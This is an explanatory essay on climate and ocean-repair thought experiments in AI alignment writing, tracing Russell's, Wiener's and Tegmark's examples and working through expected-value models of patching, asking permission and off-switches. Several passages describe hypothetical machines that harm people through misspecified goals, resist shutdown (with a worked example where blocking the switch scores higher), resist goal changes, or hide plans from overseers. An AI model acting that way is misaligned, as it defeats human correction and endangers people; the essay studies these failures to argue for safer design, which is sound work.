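# Climate and ocean-acidification fixes as examples in AI alignment writing

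## The argument these stories illustrate

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people actually want. A common example in writing about it is a machine asked to reverse ocean acidification, the fall in seawater pH caused by the carbon dioxide the sea absorbs. The machine finds a chemical reaction that restores the water, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air and people suffocate.

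The story comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He tells it in one short paragraph of *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), next to a similar story about a cure for cancer. Russell and others have told several more stories in which a machine tries to repair the climate or the sea and harms or kills people in the process. The stories differ in how people are harmed, and these differences are easier to see once the underlying argument is clear.

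### Machines with fixed objectives

An objective is what people build or tell a machine to achieve, and the machine ranks its possible actions by how well they achieve it. A navigation program whose objective is a short journey ranks routes by travel time. Russell calls this way of building machines, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine pursues it, the standard model. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) writes that "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest."

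The idea is much older than computers. Aristotle held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century, the theologian Antoine Arnauld accounted for uncertainty by proposing that people should choose the action with the best expected value, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. When AI research began in the 1940s and 1950s, researchers used this account of rational action to define an intelligent machine. Control engineers, statisticians and economists work in the same way, each minimising or maximising their own quantity.

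Russell grants that the standard model has worked very well. It is even correct for Go, because winning is all that anyone wants from the program. But Russell argues that outside such artificial settings, people have very little chance of writing down everything they care about. They instead write a misspecified objective, which omits or misstates something they care about. Russell's real-world example is social media, where companies set algorithms to maximise clicks and the algorithms learn to change users so that their clicks become easier to predict. The extent of the damage is less certain than the book suggests. In the book, Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In a later essay that shares the book's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell claims only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation.

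Russell calls the general difficulty the King Midas problem. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. He got exactly what he asked for, and discovered too late that it included his food, his drink and his family. A machine given a misspecified objective can likewise achieve it perfectly and leave its owners worse off than if the machine had broken down.

### Wiener's warnings

Russell traces the argument to Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*. According to Russell, Wiener had just seen Arthur Samuel's checkers program learn to play far better than Samuel did. Considering such machines, Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that if we use a machine whose operation we cannot effectively interfere with, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it "is the purpose which we really desire".

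Wiener stressed the condition about interference because he worried about speed. A machine may finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing, and then criticism comes too late. In his most ordinary example, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A more serious example is a machine that learns nuclear strategy from a war game. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

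Wiener (1964) returned to the subject in *God and Golem* with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a father wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener observed that magic grants wishes literally and that learning machines will probably carry out their instructions the same way. A machine set to win a war game will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless its programmers include survival in the definition of victory. Russell quotes another passage from the book, in which Wiener remarked that an inadequate view of human purpose had been fairly harmless in the past only because people lacked the technical means to act on it. Russell adds that this protection is now ending.

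Russell also credits Wiener with seeing, by 1960, that people cannot define their purposes correctly and completely. This claim is stronger than Wiener's examples support. Each example has an obvious fix once somebody notices the gap in the stated goal, such as making only as many bottles as will sell or counting survival as part of winning. In 1964, Wiener argued that people will not notice every gap in time. The designers of a goal-seeking machine would have to foresee every step of the process, whereas people normally look some way ahead and correct themselves as difficulties arise. Failsafe devices hardly help unless someone has already understood the danger. This weaker claim is probably enough for Russell's purposes, since a gap that nobody finds in time does the same damage even if someone could have found it.

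### The omitted variable

Russell argues that omitting something from a machine's objective is dangerous because the machine will often find a best solution that pushes that thing "to an extreme value" rather than leaving it alone.

A more exact version of this claim appeared five years before the book, in Russell's reply to a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In the talk, *The Myth Of AI*, which the website Edge published with replies from other scientists, Lanier (2014) argued that the fear of machines taking over was a kind of religion, and that the danger lay in devices that can do physical harm, whoever or whatever runs them. Russell's reply, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), considers a system that controls n variables and has an objective that depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme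 values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a summary published the following month by CSER, a research centre that Russell advised, keeps the proposal to change the goals of AI research but omits the sentence about variables, which explains how the harm comes about.

Suppose the plant in Wiener's bottle factory example can make up to 1,000 bottles a day and customers buy 600. The two variables are the number of bottles made and the number left over. The objective depends only on the number made, so n is 2 and k is 1. Every extra bottle raises the score, so the best plan is to make 1,000. This leaves 400 unsold each day, the largest surplus the plant can produce. Now suppose the owner makes profit the objective instead, and each bottle costs 1 to make and sells for 3.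 Each of the first 600 bottles adds 2 to the score, and each one after that subtracts 1. The best plan is then to make 600, which leaves no surplus.

The program in the first case does not aim at a surplus, but the surplus grows because it is tied to something the objective rewards and because no amount of it can outweigh one more bottle. Without such a tie, the objective would not favour pushing the variable in any direction, which is why Russell is right to write "often" and not "always". How extreme the variable becomes depends on what the machine can reach, which is Wiener's remark about technical limitations restated in terms of optimisation. The surplus stops at 400 only because the plant has no more capacity, whereas a machine able to alter the whole atmosphere could go much further before it met a limit.

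### Side effects and harm as a means

A plan of this kind can cause harm as a side effect or as a means. A side effect is harm the plan does not need in order to succeed, while harm as a means is the step by which the plan reaches its objective. To tell them apart, one can imagine that the harm does not happen and ask whether the plan would still work.

In some of these stories the harm is a side effect of reaching the goal, and in others it is the means. The suffocation in Russell's ocean story is a side effect, because the oceans would recover just the same if people could live without the missing oxygen. The bankruptcy of Wiener's factory owner is also a side effect. But Russell also describes a machine that reduces energy use by persuading people to have fewer children, until humanity eventually disappears. The shrinking population is what saves the energy, so the plan would fail if people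 had the children anyway. Harm is also the means in the cancer story, where the machine gives tumours to every living person because it needs patients to test its drugs on, and in "The Monkey's Paw", where the £200 is compensation for the death.

Russell does not distinguish harms that are side effects from harms that are the means to the objective, and treats all of these cases as objectives with something missing. That description fits, since each objective gives no weight to the people who suffer, but the two kinds of harm differ in how hard they are to fix. A modest change of method may remove a side effect. For example, a chemist might look for another reaction that does not use up the oxygen. When the harm is the means, banning it rules out the plan itself, and the machine must find another way to reach its objective or fail to reach it. Environmental stories include both kinds. People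 depend on the air and the water, so an environmental repair can hurt them as a side effect. They also burn the fuel that causes the problem, so a machine could make progress on it by reducing the number of people.

### Five features for comparison

Russell's account has five features by which one can compare the various versions of these stories.

1. People supply the goal. The machine has no objectives of its own, and Russell sees no need to imagine a consciousness that invents some.
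2. The machine bears no ill will. Russell thinks that films about computers waking up and hating humans miss the point, because a machine needs only competence to be dangerous.
3. The harm comes from what the goal leaves out. The goal itself may be a noble one, and the machine achieves it.
4. Patching does not cure the problem. Patching means adding prohibitions to an objective one at a time, as each bad result comes to light.
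5. The remedy is uncertainty about the objective. Russell wants a machine that knows it does not fully know what people want, and so asks and defers.

Russell's objection to patching concerns mistakes that are too serious to make even once, and it has much less force against patching in general. In his book, a passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible, and the car goes at 180 miles per hour. When the passenger adds that it must keep to the speed limit, it swerves through traffic to stay at the limit, and perhaps pushes other cars aside at the terminal. Russell concedes that with enough additions, the car ends up driving roughly like a skilled person in a bit of a hurry. Patching works here because a car does only local damage, and because engineers can find its failures in simulators and over millions of test miles with a professional driver ready to take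 over. For a superintelligent machine that acts on the whole planet, there is no simulator, and there may be no second attempt.

Russell's proposed remedy is a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do and say, so it treats a request as evidence of what someone wants rather than the final definition of it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), an article for the Future of Life Institute, Russell applies this to Midas. He says a good robot would have asked the king whether he meant to include his food, drink and relatives, and suggested that he point at things and say a magic word instead.

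Such deference can follow from a robot's uncertainty about what its owner wants, without a separate rule requiring it. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth minus 10. Carrying out the plan immediately has an expected value of 2. If the robot instead announces the plan and leaves the off-switch within reach, an owner who knows what she wants will stop the bad plan and allow the good one, which raises the expected value to 6. A robot that is certain of the plan's worth gains nothing by waiting and loses something if the owner stops it, so it has a reason to disable the switch. Conn reports that Russell and colleagues at Berkeley found this contrast between fixed and uncertain objectives in a formal model. Waiting is worth less if the owner would often stop good plans or allow bad ones.

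Uncertainty about the objective also affects how a machine treats an omitted variable. Under a fixed objective, the machine is free to use any variable that nobody mentioned, but a machine that is uncertain how much people value some feature of the world has a reason to leave it roughly as it is, since people may well care about it and have forgotten to mention it. Russell cites work in which machines of this kind tend towards "minimally invasive" behaviour.

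All five features come from Russell, so they measure how closely another version follows his argument. A version can depart from them without being worse. For instance, a writer warning about machines that form their own goals has no reason to keep the feature that people supply the goal.

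## The dam and the geoengineering project: people as bystanders

Several years before Russell's book, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark explained the dangers of AI with a story about people who build a hydroelectric dam and flood an anthill. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded in 2014, repeats the story on its introductory page about AI, alongside an example of a superintelligent system that damages the ecosystem while carrying out a geoengineering project. Neither the builders nor the system set out to hurt the victims, who are simply in the way.

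### The dam and the anthill

The comparison had appeared by January 2015. Edge, the website that had published Lanier's talk, asked nearly 200 public intellectuals what they thought about machines that think. *What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015) dates their essays to that month. In one of them, *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) listed eight common arguments he considered red herrings. One was that AI is not intrinsically malevolent. He agreed, but replied that its goals may one day clash with ours. People don't generally hate ants, he wrote, but "if we want to build a hydroelectric dam and there's an anthill there", it's "too bad for the ants".

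Tegmark added an environmental purpose to the dam example in *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, a conversation with the journalist David Pogue for the October 2015 issue of Scientific American. He asks Pogue to imagine running a plant that will bring green energy to a large region of the United States. Just before turning the water on, Pogue discovers an anthill in the flood zone. Tegmark says that going ahead would not make Pogue "an evil ant-killer" and that the ants would die because their goals were not aligned with his and he was more powerful.

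The version that made the news came from the physicist Stephen Hawking, in a question-and-answer session on the discussion site Reddit. The site began collecting questions on 27 July 2015, and *Science AMA Series* (Hawking and r/Science AMAs, 2023) gives 8 October as the date the session was archived. UPI (2015) reported his answers that day. Hawking told a teacher that the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence". He said the teacher was probably not "an evil ant-hater who steps on ants out of malice", but that someone in charge of "a hydroelectric green energy project" would still flood an anthill in the region.

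Tegmark therefore published the dam and anthill example about nine months before Hawking. Who first described the dam as a green-energy project is less clear. Pogue also wrote a column about Tegmark for Scientific American, *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?*, and a blog's copy of it is dated 22 September. If the column and the interview came from one conversation, Tegmark gave his green-energy version at least two weeks before Hawking's answers appeared. But Hawking spent weeks composing his replies and may have finished this one earlier.

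The comparison most likely passed from Tegmark to Hawking, who sat on the institute's scientific advisory board. In another answer, Hawking expects human-level AI to be "either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity", which closely matches a line in Tegmark's January essay. These resemblances don't show whether Hawking borrowed the wording himself or Tegmark helped with the draft.

The institute soon copied Hawking in turn. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, reposted Hawking's answers on its website on 12 October. The comparison now appears twice in the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, once nearly in Hawking's words and once nearly in those of Tegmark's January essay, both times without credit. The institute's catalogue, *Our content*, dates the page to 14 November 2015. After Hawking's death, YHouse's *Symbiotic AI*, posted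 on 5 November 2018, quoted his version almost unchanged from his last writings, which the *Sunday Times* had just printed and which came out that autumn as *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*.

### What the ants show

The builders want electricity and plan to flood a valley to produce it. The ants drown because they live there. Their deaths are a side effect, since the turbines would run just as well if the ants had moved uphill beforehand. The ants cannot interfere with the dam, so the example doesn't address how the builders would treat resistance.

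The story is a good answer to the idea that only a hostile machine could be dangerous, since the builders feel nothing about the ants and still kill them. But they do so because they give the ants' survival almost no weight, not only because they are powerful. In 1978, the US Supreme Court stopped work on the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish, the snail darter. The fish was as powerless as the ants, but a law gave its survival weight, and this protected it until Congress overrode the decision a year later. Applying the comparison to AI therefore requires a separate reason to expect that a machine would give people as little weight as builders give ants.

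The dam story does not contain a misspecified objective. People take the part of the machine and ants take the part of people, but the ants did not create the builders or tell them what to do. The people who chose the goal get the electricity they wanted and have no cause to regret it, whereas Midas regrets his wish as soon as he tries to eat. Leaving the ants out of the plan was not a mistake about what the builders wanted. Russell's remedy would not save the ants, because an engineer who was unsure of the objective would consult her employers, not the ants.

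The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) has a better illustration of a misspecified goal, in which the reader must reduce traffic congestion in San Francisco regardless of the consequences. Retiming the traffic lights would help, but closing all the bridges from 5 to 10 a.m. would help more by keeping cars out of the city. The people who wanted less congestion are the ones who suffer, and their goal clearly left out the purpose of traffic, which is to get people where they are going. Tegmark treated the two ideas separately when he spoke to Pogue, using the ants to explain why goals must be aligned and King Midas to explain why a machine that obeys literally is still a problem.

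The teacher who questioned Hawking had already supplied the missing idea by describing software with no motives of its own that ruthlessly optimises "a function that we ourselves wrote and designed". The teacher asked whether Hawking's view was compatible with this. As part of the answer, the ants illustrate what such a function might do to people it ignores. The World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015), a summary from the same month, loses this connection by shortening the question to "Is Artificial Intelligence evil?" By 2018, YHouse was presenting the passage as a warning about what happens once AI "develops a will of its own". The comparison invites this reading because the dam builders do have wills of their own, but the reading omits the first feature of Russell's account, that people supply the goal.

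### The geoengineering project

In the Future of Life Institute's other example, people do supply the goal. They give a superintelligent system an "ambitious geoengineering project", a deliberate large-scale intervention in the Earth's climate, such as spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet. The system "might wreak havoc with our ecosystem" without aiming to, and it might also regard people who try to stop it as a threat.

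The institute gives this as an example of an AI that people program to do something beneficial but that uses a destructive method to do it. It contrasts such cases with autonomous weapons, which people program to kill. The anthill example comes immediately afterward as a summary of both dangers, although it doesn't fit either very closely.

The example is one sentence long and leaves out most of the steps. It describes the goal only as a project of some kind and gives no plan. The harm is to "our ecosystem", so people presumably suffer because they depend on it. The system's objective might be a lower average temperature, for example, and it might spray particles that achieve this but also weaken the monsoon. Rainfall would then be the omitted variable, and drought would be a side effect. The institute's sentence doesn't specify this plan, and without any plan a reader cannot judge whether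 the havoc is likely.

*Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* is unsigned, but Tegmark may well have written the sentence about the geoengineering project. The sentence just before it describes a car told to reach the airport as fast as possible, whose passenger arrives "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". Tegmark had used the same joke in Pogue's column by September 2015. However, a colleague could have added the geoengineering sentence to his material.

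Its date is also uncertain. The institute dates the whole page to 14 November 2015 but has revised it since then. The page now includes a long section on myths about AI, which the institute's catalogue lists as a separate article from 7 August 2016. Pressenza, a news agency, and Futurism's *What is AI?* both reprinted the page without that section, so they may preserve an earlier version. Both include the geoengineering sentence and the misprint "a ambitious", which shows how closely they copied. SwissCognitive (2017) also posted some of the page's text on 21 September, crediting the institute, and a blog reposted *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) the following February.

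### Why a machine might resist

The institute's sentence doesn't explain why the system would treat people who try to stop it as a threat. The usual explanation relies on instrumental goals, which a machine adopts because they help it achieve some other goal. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) draws on the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom to argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with better hardware, better software and a better model of the world. Shutdown would deprive a machine of all its hardware, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down whatever its goal is. Hawking made the same point on Reddit, also crediting Omohundro, and added that a machine would seek more resources, which could be a problem for the people using them.

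Suppose the geoengineering system scores 100 if it completes the project and 0 if people stop it. If it estimates a 30 per cent chance that they will use the off-switch, leaving the switch alone has an expected score of 70. Trying to block the switch has a 90 per cent chance of working, and if it fails, people will notice and shut the system down for good, so trying has an expected score of 90. The system does better by resisting, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival. If the chance of being stopped were only 5 per cent, leaving the switch alone would have an expected score of 95, and the system would do better not to resist.

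The system would therefore not necessarily resist, and the institute was right to write "might". But the havoc and the resistance are connected. The more havoc the project causes, the more likely people are to try to stop it, and the more the system gains by preventing them. This reasoning assumes that the system's objective is fixed. The robot Conn describes is uncertain about its objective, so it would treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that its plan was bad.

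People who try to intervene are no longer bystanders. The damage to the ecosystem is a side effect, but anything the system does to keep people away from the switch is a means to its goal, because the project fails if they reach it. A system that can hide its plans or talk people out of intervening may not need to injure anyone. The institute's FAQ suggests, more mildly, that such systems might treat efforts to control them as "impediments".

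Tegmark's version of the argument also includes what he calls goal retention, which makes patching harder. A machine pursuing a goal has a reason to keep it, because a version of itself with a different goal would do less to achieve the present one. Tegmark compares this to refusing a brain implant that would raise your IQ but make you want to kill your loved ones. If engineers noticed the failing monsoon and tried to add rainfall to the system's objective, the system would expect the change to reduce cooling, so it would have a reason to resist the change as well as the off-switch. People could still patch the objective before turning the system on, but only if they already knew about the risk to the monsoon.

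Tegmark himself doubts that goal retention is reliable. He imagines an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but then learns enough about human consciousness to conclude that souls don't exist, which makes its goal meaningless. He also points out that people use contraceptives even though they understand that evolution shaped them to reproduce. A machine that understood its own design might likewise lose interest in its assigned goal.

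The first of these doubts is weak when applied to an environmental goal. Tegmark thinks that only goals stated purely in physical quantities are certain to stay well defined as a machine grows more intelligent. Average temperature is such a quantity, so a machine could pursue a climate target indefinitely. But Tegmark sees no reason to believe that any goal of this kind would guarantee human survival, and a climate target does not include people's welfare. The second doubt still applies, although a system that stopped pursuing its climate goal would not necessarily become safer.

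### Other bystander stories before 2019

Both the general argument and the ant comparison also appear without a dam or a climate project. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), published a month before Tegmark's essay, warns that human extinction could be a side effect of a machine "rationally using all available resources in pursuit of its goals". It mentions climate change only as another problem that takes decades of research and coordination to manage. Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* (October 2016) discusses a talk in which the writer Sam Harris compared people's place in a future AI's projects to that of ants on a building site. The post objects that Harris treats intelligence as a single scale, without asking what the machine is supposed to be better at.

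Neither of these involves a machine told to repair the environment. The geoengineering sentence does, though an earlier essay or novel may have used the same idea. A worthy goal like this suits the purpose of alignment writers. *Desired behaviors*, a paper on the ethics of machine learning, observes that in this literature, the more unexpectedly an imagined system subverts "an apparently benevolent goal", the more the story seems to prove that nobody could control such systems. The institute's sentence has the benevolent goal but no surprising plan, so it proves very little.

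Russell's 2019 stories do include a plan. He may have known the institute's example, since he sat on its advisory board and worked with its founders on their open letter about AI research. He and Tegmark also co-wrote the research agenda behind the letter, which *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Tegmark, 2016) defended against the charge of being "anti-AI". The institute's example may have influenced him, but his ocean story includes a specific chemical reaction that does the damage, which the geoengineering sentence lacks.

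## The ocean story: a repair that uses up the oxygen

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) tells the ocean story to answer an objection. He has just blamed social media algorithms for damaging society in order to maximise advertising revenue. A reader might reply that advertising revenue was a poor goal and that people need only give machines better ones. Russell therefore asks the reader to imagine a future superintelligent system with a noble goal, and offers two examples.

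### Noble goals in the book

Russell imagines giving a machine the noble goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of the disease every 3.5 seconds. Within hours, the machine has read the entire biomedical literature and identified millions of untested compounds that might work. Within weeks, it has given every living person several tumours of different kinds, because this is the fastest way to run the trials.

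The plan is monstrous, but it makes sense if only speed counts. One death every 3.5 seconds is about 9 million a year, or three dying patients per compound if the machine has three million compounds to test. Giving tumours to all 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would provide more than 2,500 patients per compound, and the machine would not have to wait for anyone to fall ill.

In Russell's other example, the reader asks the machine to counter the rapid acidification of the oceans. The machine develops a new catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction without being consumed. The catalyst allows an extremely fast reaction between the sea and the air. This reaction restores the oceans' pH but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, "leaving us to asphyxiate slowly and painfully".

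Both stories answer the objection, since few people would call either goal ignoble. But only the cancer story clearly shows a machine pushing an omitted variable to an extreme value, because that machine keeps giving people tumours until everyone has one. The ocean machine stops after using a quarter of the oxygen, presumably because the sea has recovered.

The harm in the ocean story depends on how much oxygen the repair reaction needs, and Russell doesn't say what the reaction is. If it needed only a hundred-thousandth of the oxygen, the machine would still give no weight to people's breathing, but nobody would notice.

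Russell doesn't dwell on either story. He calls such world-ending scenarios "unsubtle" and turns to a slower danger he calls "mental asphyxiation". His example is the opening of Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, in which a superintelligent machine gradually takes control of the world's economy and politics while remaining almost undetected.

Russell expects such machines to have more ordinary goals than saving the oceans, such as profit, engagement and high scores on surveys of user happiness. A machine could pursue these goals by changing people's circumstances, for instance by offering them money or threatening them, but Russell thinks this is expensive and difficult for a computer. Changing what people want is much easier for a machine that is in contact with them for hours every day and controls what information they see. Dismissing the ocean story as far-fetched therefore doesn't answer this worry,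 which Russell discusses on the next page of the book.

### Fish, seaweed and a 13-euro coffee

Russell told the story again in a 2022 interview for a World Economic Forum podcast. The presenter, Robin Pomeroy, asked whether people would one day tell machines to fix climate change and give them six months or so to do it. He recalled that Russell had described a machine that fixes ocean acidification in one of his 2021 Reith Lectures, an annual BBC series, and asked him what the problem was.

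Russell began his answer with an example about coffee. When you ask someone to fetch you a cup, he said, you don't mean that this should be their life's mission, even if they have to kill everybody else in Starbucks to get it before closing time. A machine's fixed objective, by contrast, has to include everything that matters. He then turned to the oceans, describing the reaction as working "extremely efficiently", where the book calls it "incredibly rapid". He also said the loss of oxygen would "apparently" kill people over several hours, a figure the book doesn't give.

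The book uses the story to show that a good goal doesn't make a machine safe, while the interview uses it to show that drafting the objective carefully doesn't either. In the interview, Russell imagines someone who adds atmospheric oxygen to the objective. The reaction might then poison all the fish as a side effect, so the person forbids that too. The seaweed comes next, "and on and on and on".

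The passenger in Russell's self-driving car can survive a bad ride and give a better instruction next time, but nobody would be left to correct the mistake that used up the oxygen. People would have to think of the fish and the seaweed before letting the machine act, which is much harder than responding to something that has already gone wrong.

Russell has given two reasons why people don't need such lists when they ask each other for things. In Aventine's podcast interview *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, he says that a passenger who asks a taxi driver to go to the airport doesn't have to add that the driver should avoid mowing down pedestrians, because the driver interprets the request against "a whole background of shared understanding".

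The coffee example in the World Economic Forum interview shows what happens when that understanding is not enough. If you send someone for coffee at the George V hotel in Paris, where Russell thinks a cup costs 13 euros, they could reasonably come back and ask whether you are sure, or whether they should go next door. They ask because they don't know how much you are willing to pay. In the same way, someone repainting your house asks before taking off the drainpipes.

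Russell said that the AI systems of the time lacked this ability. Chatbots now often ask users what they mean, but Russell wants a machine to ask because it is uncertain about the objective. Such a machine would ask permission before "getting rid of all the oxygen" (the retelling says all of it rather than a quarter). It may not know whether people would like the result, and it aims to avoid doing anything they dislike, so it has an incentive to ask.

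Russell applies the same reasoning to the off-switch. If people want to switch the machine off, he said, "it actually wants to be switched off". He is more cautious in his essay *If We Succeed*, from the same year, where he writes that an uncertain robot has a "nonnegative incentive" to let people switch it off. This means only that the robot doesn't expect to do worse by letting them.

### What the film's editors kept

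TED-Ed, which makes short educational animations, produced a film from the same interview. Open Culture's *How Will AI Change the World* (2022) featured the film that December, and TED-Ed released an audio version, *How will AI change the world?* (2023), the following March. The film's words appear in GoTranscript's *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*, which doesn't name the film but opens with the first lines of TED-Ed's description of it. The World Economic Forum had already published a video version of the interview, with a transcript, in June 2022. The editors of the film and the video cut Russell's answer about the oceans differently.

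| Part of Russell's answer | Podcast | Forum's video | TED-Ed film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching coffee is not a life's mission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The repair uses a quarter of the oxygen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People add the oxygen, the fish and the seaweed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People know that they don't know all that others care about | Yes | No | Yes |
| The 13-euro coffee and the drainpipes | Yes | No | Yes |
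| An uncertain machine asks before removing the oxygen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Why the machine asks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Why it lets people switch it off | Yes | Yes | No |
| Certainty about the objective leads to "psychopathic" behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |

TED-Ed's editors left the ocean story almost unchanged, including all three patches. They mostly cut explanations. In the podcast, Russell explains that the person fetching coffee asks because they don't know how much you want to spend, but the film goes straight from the question to the remark that asking is perfectly normal. Russell also explains why a machine would have an incentive to ask about the oxygen, but the film skips from the machine asking permission to the conclusion that "in all these senses" control comes from the machine's uncertainty. That phrase originally covered both asking and the off-switch, but the film doesn't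 mention the off-switch.

Without these explanations, a viewer could easily think that programmers should add one more rule, like the rule about the fish, telling the machine to ask. Russell claims that a machine with the right kind of uncertainty would ask without such a rule. But the film says that the behaviour begins when a system knows that it doesn't know the objective, so an attentive viewer could work out the rest.

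The Forum's editors did roughly the opposite. Their video explains why the machine asks but leaves out the coffee and drainpipe examples, which make asking seem ordinary. In the video's transcript, the machine also wants to avoid doing anything that is "just preferred", which reverses the meaning of "dispreferred" in the podcast's transcript.

Russell can make the argument without an environmental story. *If We Succeed* compares people who write objectives to someone who is granted three wishes by a genie and always uses the third to undo the first two. In *AI Regulation*, for a US Senate hearing the following year, Russell (2023) illustrated the King Midas problem with social media algorithms that maximise clicks. He had expected readers of the book to dismiss a similar example because the goal was ignoble. For a political audience, the example has the advantage that the algorithms already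 exist.

### Why one prohibition leads to another

An invented example with numbers shows why the list of patches can grow so long. Suppose a machine can use process A to repair the sea. Each unit of A restores 10 per cent of the lost pH and uses 2.5 per cent of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and the machine can run up to 10 units. Its objective counts only pH, so each unit raises the score and the loss of oxygen doesn't lower it. The machine therefore plans to run all 10 units, which would restore all the lost pH and remove 25 per cent of the oxygen.

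The machine's owners read the plan in time and limit the loss of oxygen to 1 per cent. The machine can now run only 0.4 units of A, which would restore 4 per cent of the lost pH. Process B would restore 90 per cent without using oxygen, but it would kill the fish. The machine did not choose B earlier because A scored 100. Now B scores highest, so the machine switches to it.

The owners forbid killing fish, so the machine switches to process C, which restores 80 per cent but kills the seaweed. When they forbid that too, it chooses process D, which restores 30 per cent and does no harm.

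Patching works in this example, but only after the owners add three prohibitions, one for each harmful process that scored better than D. If the machine had known only A and D, the limit on oxygen would have been enough. A more capable machine would know more processes, and each new one could require another prohibition, but the owners would be no better at foreseeing harm. Russell describes a similar pattern in social media, writing "the better the AI, the worse the outcome", because more capable algorithms could manipulate people more effectively.

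If the owners forbade the machine to change anything except the pH, it could not treat the sea at all, because every process changes something else, even if only the temperature of the water. The owners need the machine to distinguish between changes that people care about and changes that they don't, and they cannot list all of these in advance.

### Why a doubtful machine asks

Now suppose the machine is ready to run process A at full strength and can accurately predict how much oxygen this will use, but is uncertain whether people would object. The repair is worth 10 if they don't object and minus 1,000 if they do. The machine estimates only a 1 per cent chance that they will. Asking them first causes a delay, which subtracts 0.1, and if they object the machine will drop the plan, which is worth 0. These numbers are also invented.

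- Acting immediately is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1.
- Asking first is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 − 0.1 = 9.8.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.

The machine therefore asks, even though it assigns a 99 per cent probability to nobody missing the oxygen. Asking is worthwhile because it has almost no downside and a "no" would prevent a loss of 1,000.

Uncertainty makes a difference only if the machine can still learn more about what people want. If the same machine had no way to ask, it would compare −0.1 with 0 and leave the sea as it was, even though it thought people would almost certainly welcome the repair. In *If We Succeed*, Russell explains that when a machine can never resolve its uncertainty about the objective, one can replace the possible objectives with their average. The machine then behaves as if it had a fixed objective.

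Asking is better than acting immediately whenever the chance of an objection, multiplied by the loss from acting against it, is greater than the loss from asking. If those losses are 1,000 and 0.1, asking is better at any chance above 1 in 10,000. If the machine were only going to take a bucket of seawater for testing, the loss from acting against an objection might be 1. With a 1 per cent chance of an objection, the expected loss would be 0.01, which is less than the loss from asking, so the machine would go ahead.

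A machine that weighed the trouble of asking would ask much less often than a common picture of Russell's proposal suggests. It would behave like the house painter, who asks about the drainpipes but not about every brush stroke. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), a report on the Reith Lectures, presents the common picture, describing machines that will "constantly be asking" whether they are doing the right thing.

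The machine also wouldn't ask if it were almost certain of the answer. If it thinks there is a 99.9 per cent chance that people will object to losing the oxygen, asking is worth 0.001 × 10 − 0.1 = −0.09. That is slightly worse than doing nothing, so the machine drops the plan and looks for another process.

Running out of oxygen is an odd example to illustrate asking permission, because a machine that knew even a little about people would be nearly certain that they want to keep breathing. Asking is more useful when people might reasonably give either answer, for example if a process would turn part of the sea green or close a fishery for two years.

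### What asking depends on

Russell hopes to prove mathematically that machines of this kind are safe. Cheng, in *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports that Russell was still presenting "provably beneficial AI" at Oxford in February 2025, and describes it as systems whose actions people can bound and control with mathematical guarantees. These guarantees depend on their assumptions, and the ocean example relies on several that might not hold.

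If the machine doesn't foresee that process A will use up oxygen, it values the plan at 10 and has no reason to ask about the air. Uncertainty about what people want doesn't correct a mistake about what the reaction does. A superintelligent machine might be unlikely to make such a mistake, but people could give a less capable one enough power to do serious damage.

The machine must also consider an objection possible. If it puts the chance at zero, acting is worth 10 and asking is worth 9.9, so it acts. Evidence could not change that estimate, because in standard probability theory a probability that starts at exactly zero stays at zero. Russell's formal results include a condition of this kind. In *If We Succeed*, he says one can show that an uncertain robot won't leave people worse off on average, but only under certain assumptions about its initial beliefs, including their "support", meaning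 which possibilities the robot considers at all.

The machine's builders must therefore give it initial beliefs broad enough to allow for preferences they forgot to mention, which is probably easier than listing those preferences. They could have the machine assume that people might care about any feature of the world, including the oxygen, until it learns otherwise. But they would still have to describe the world in a way that includes the relevant features.

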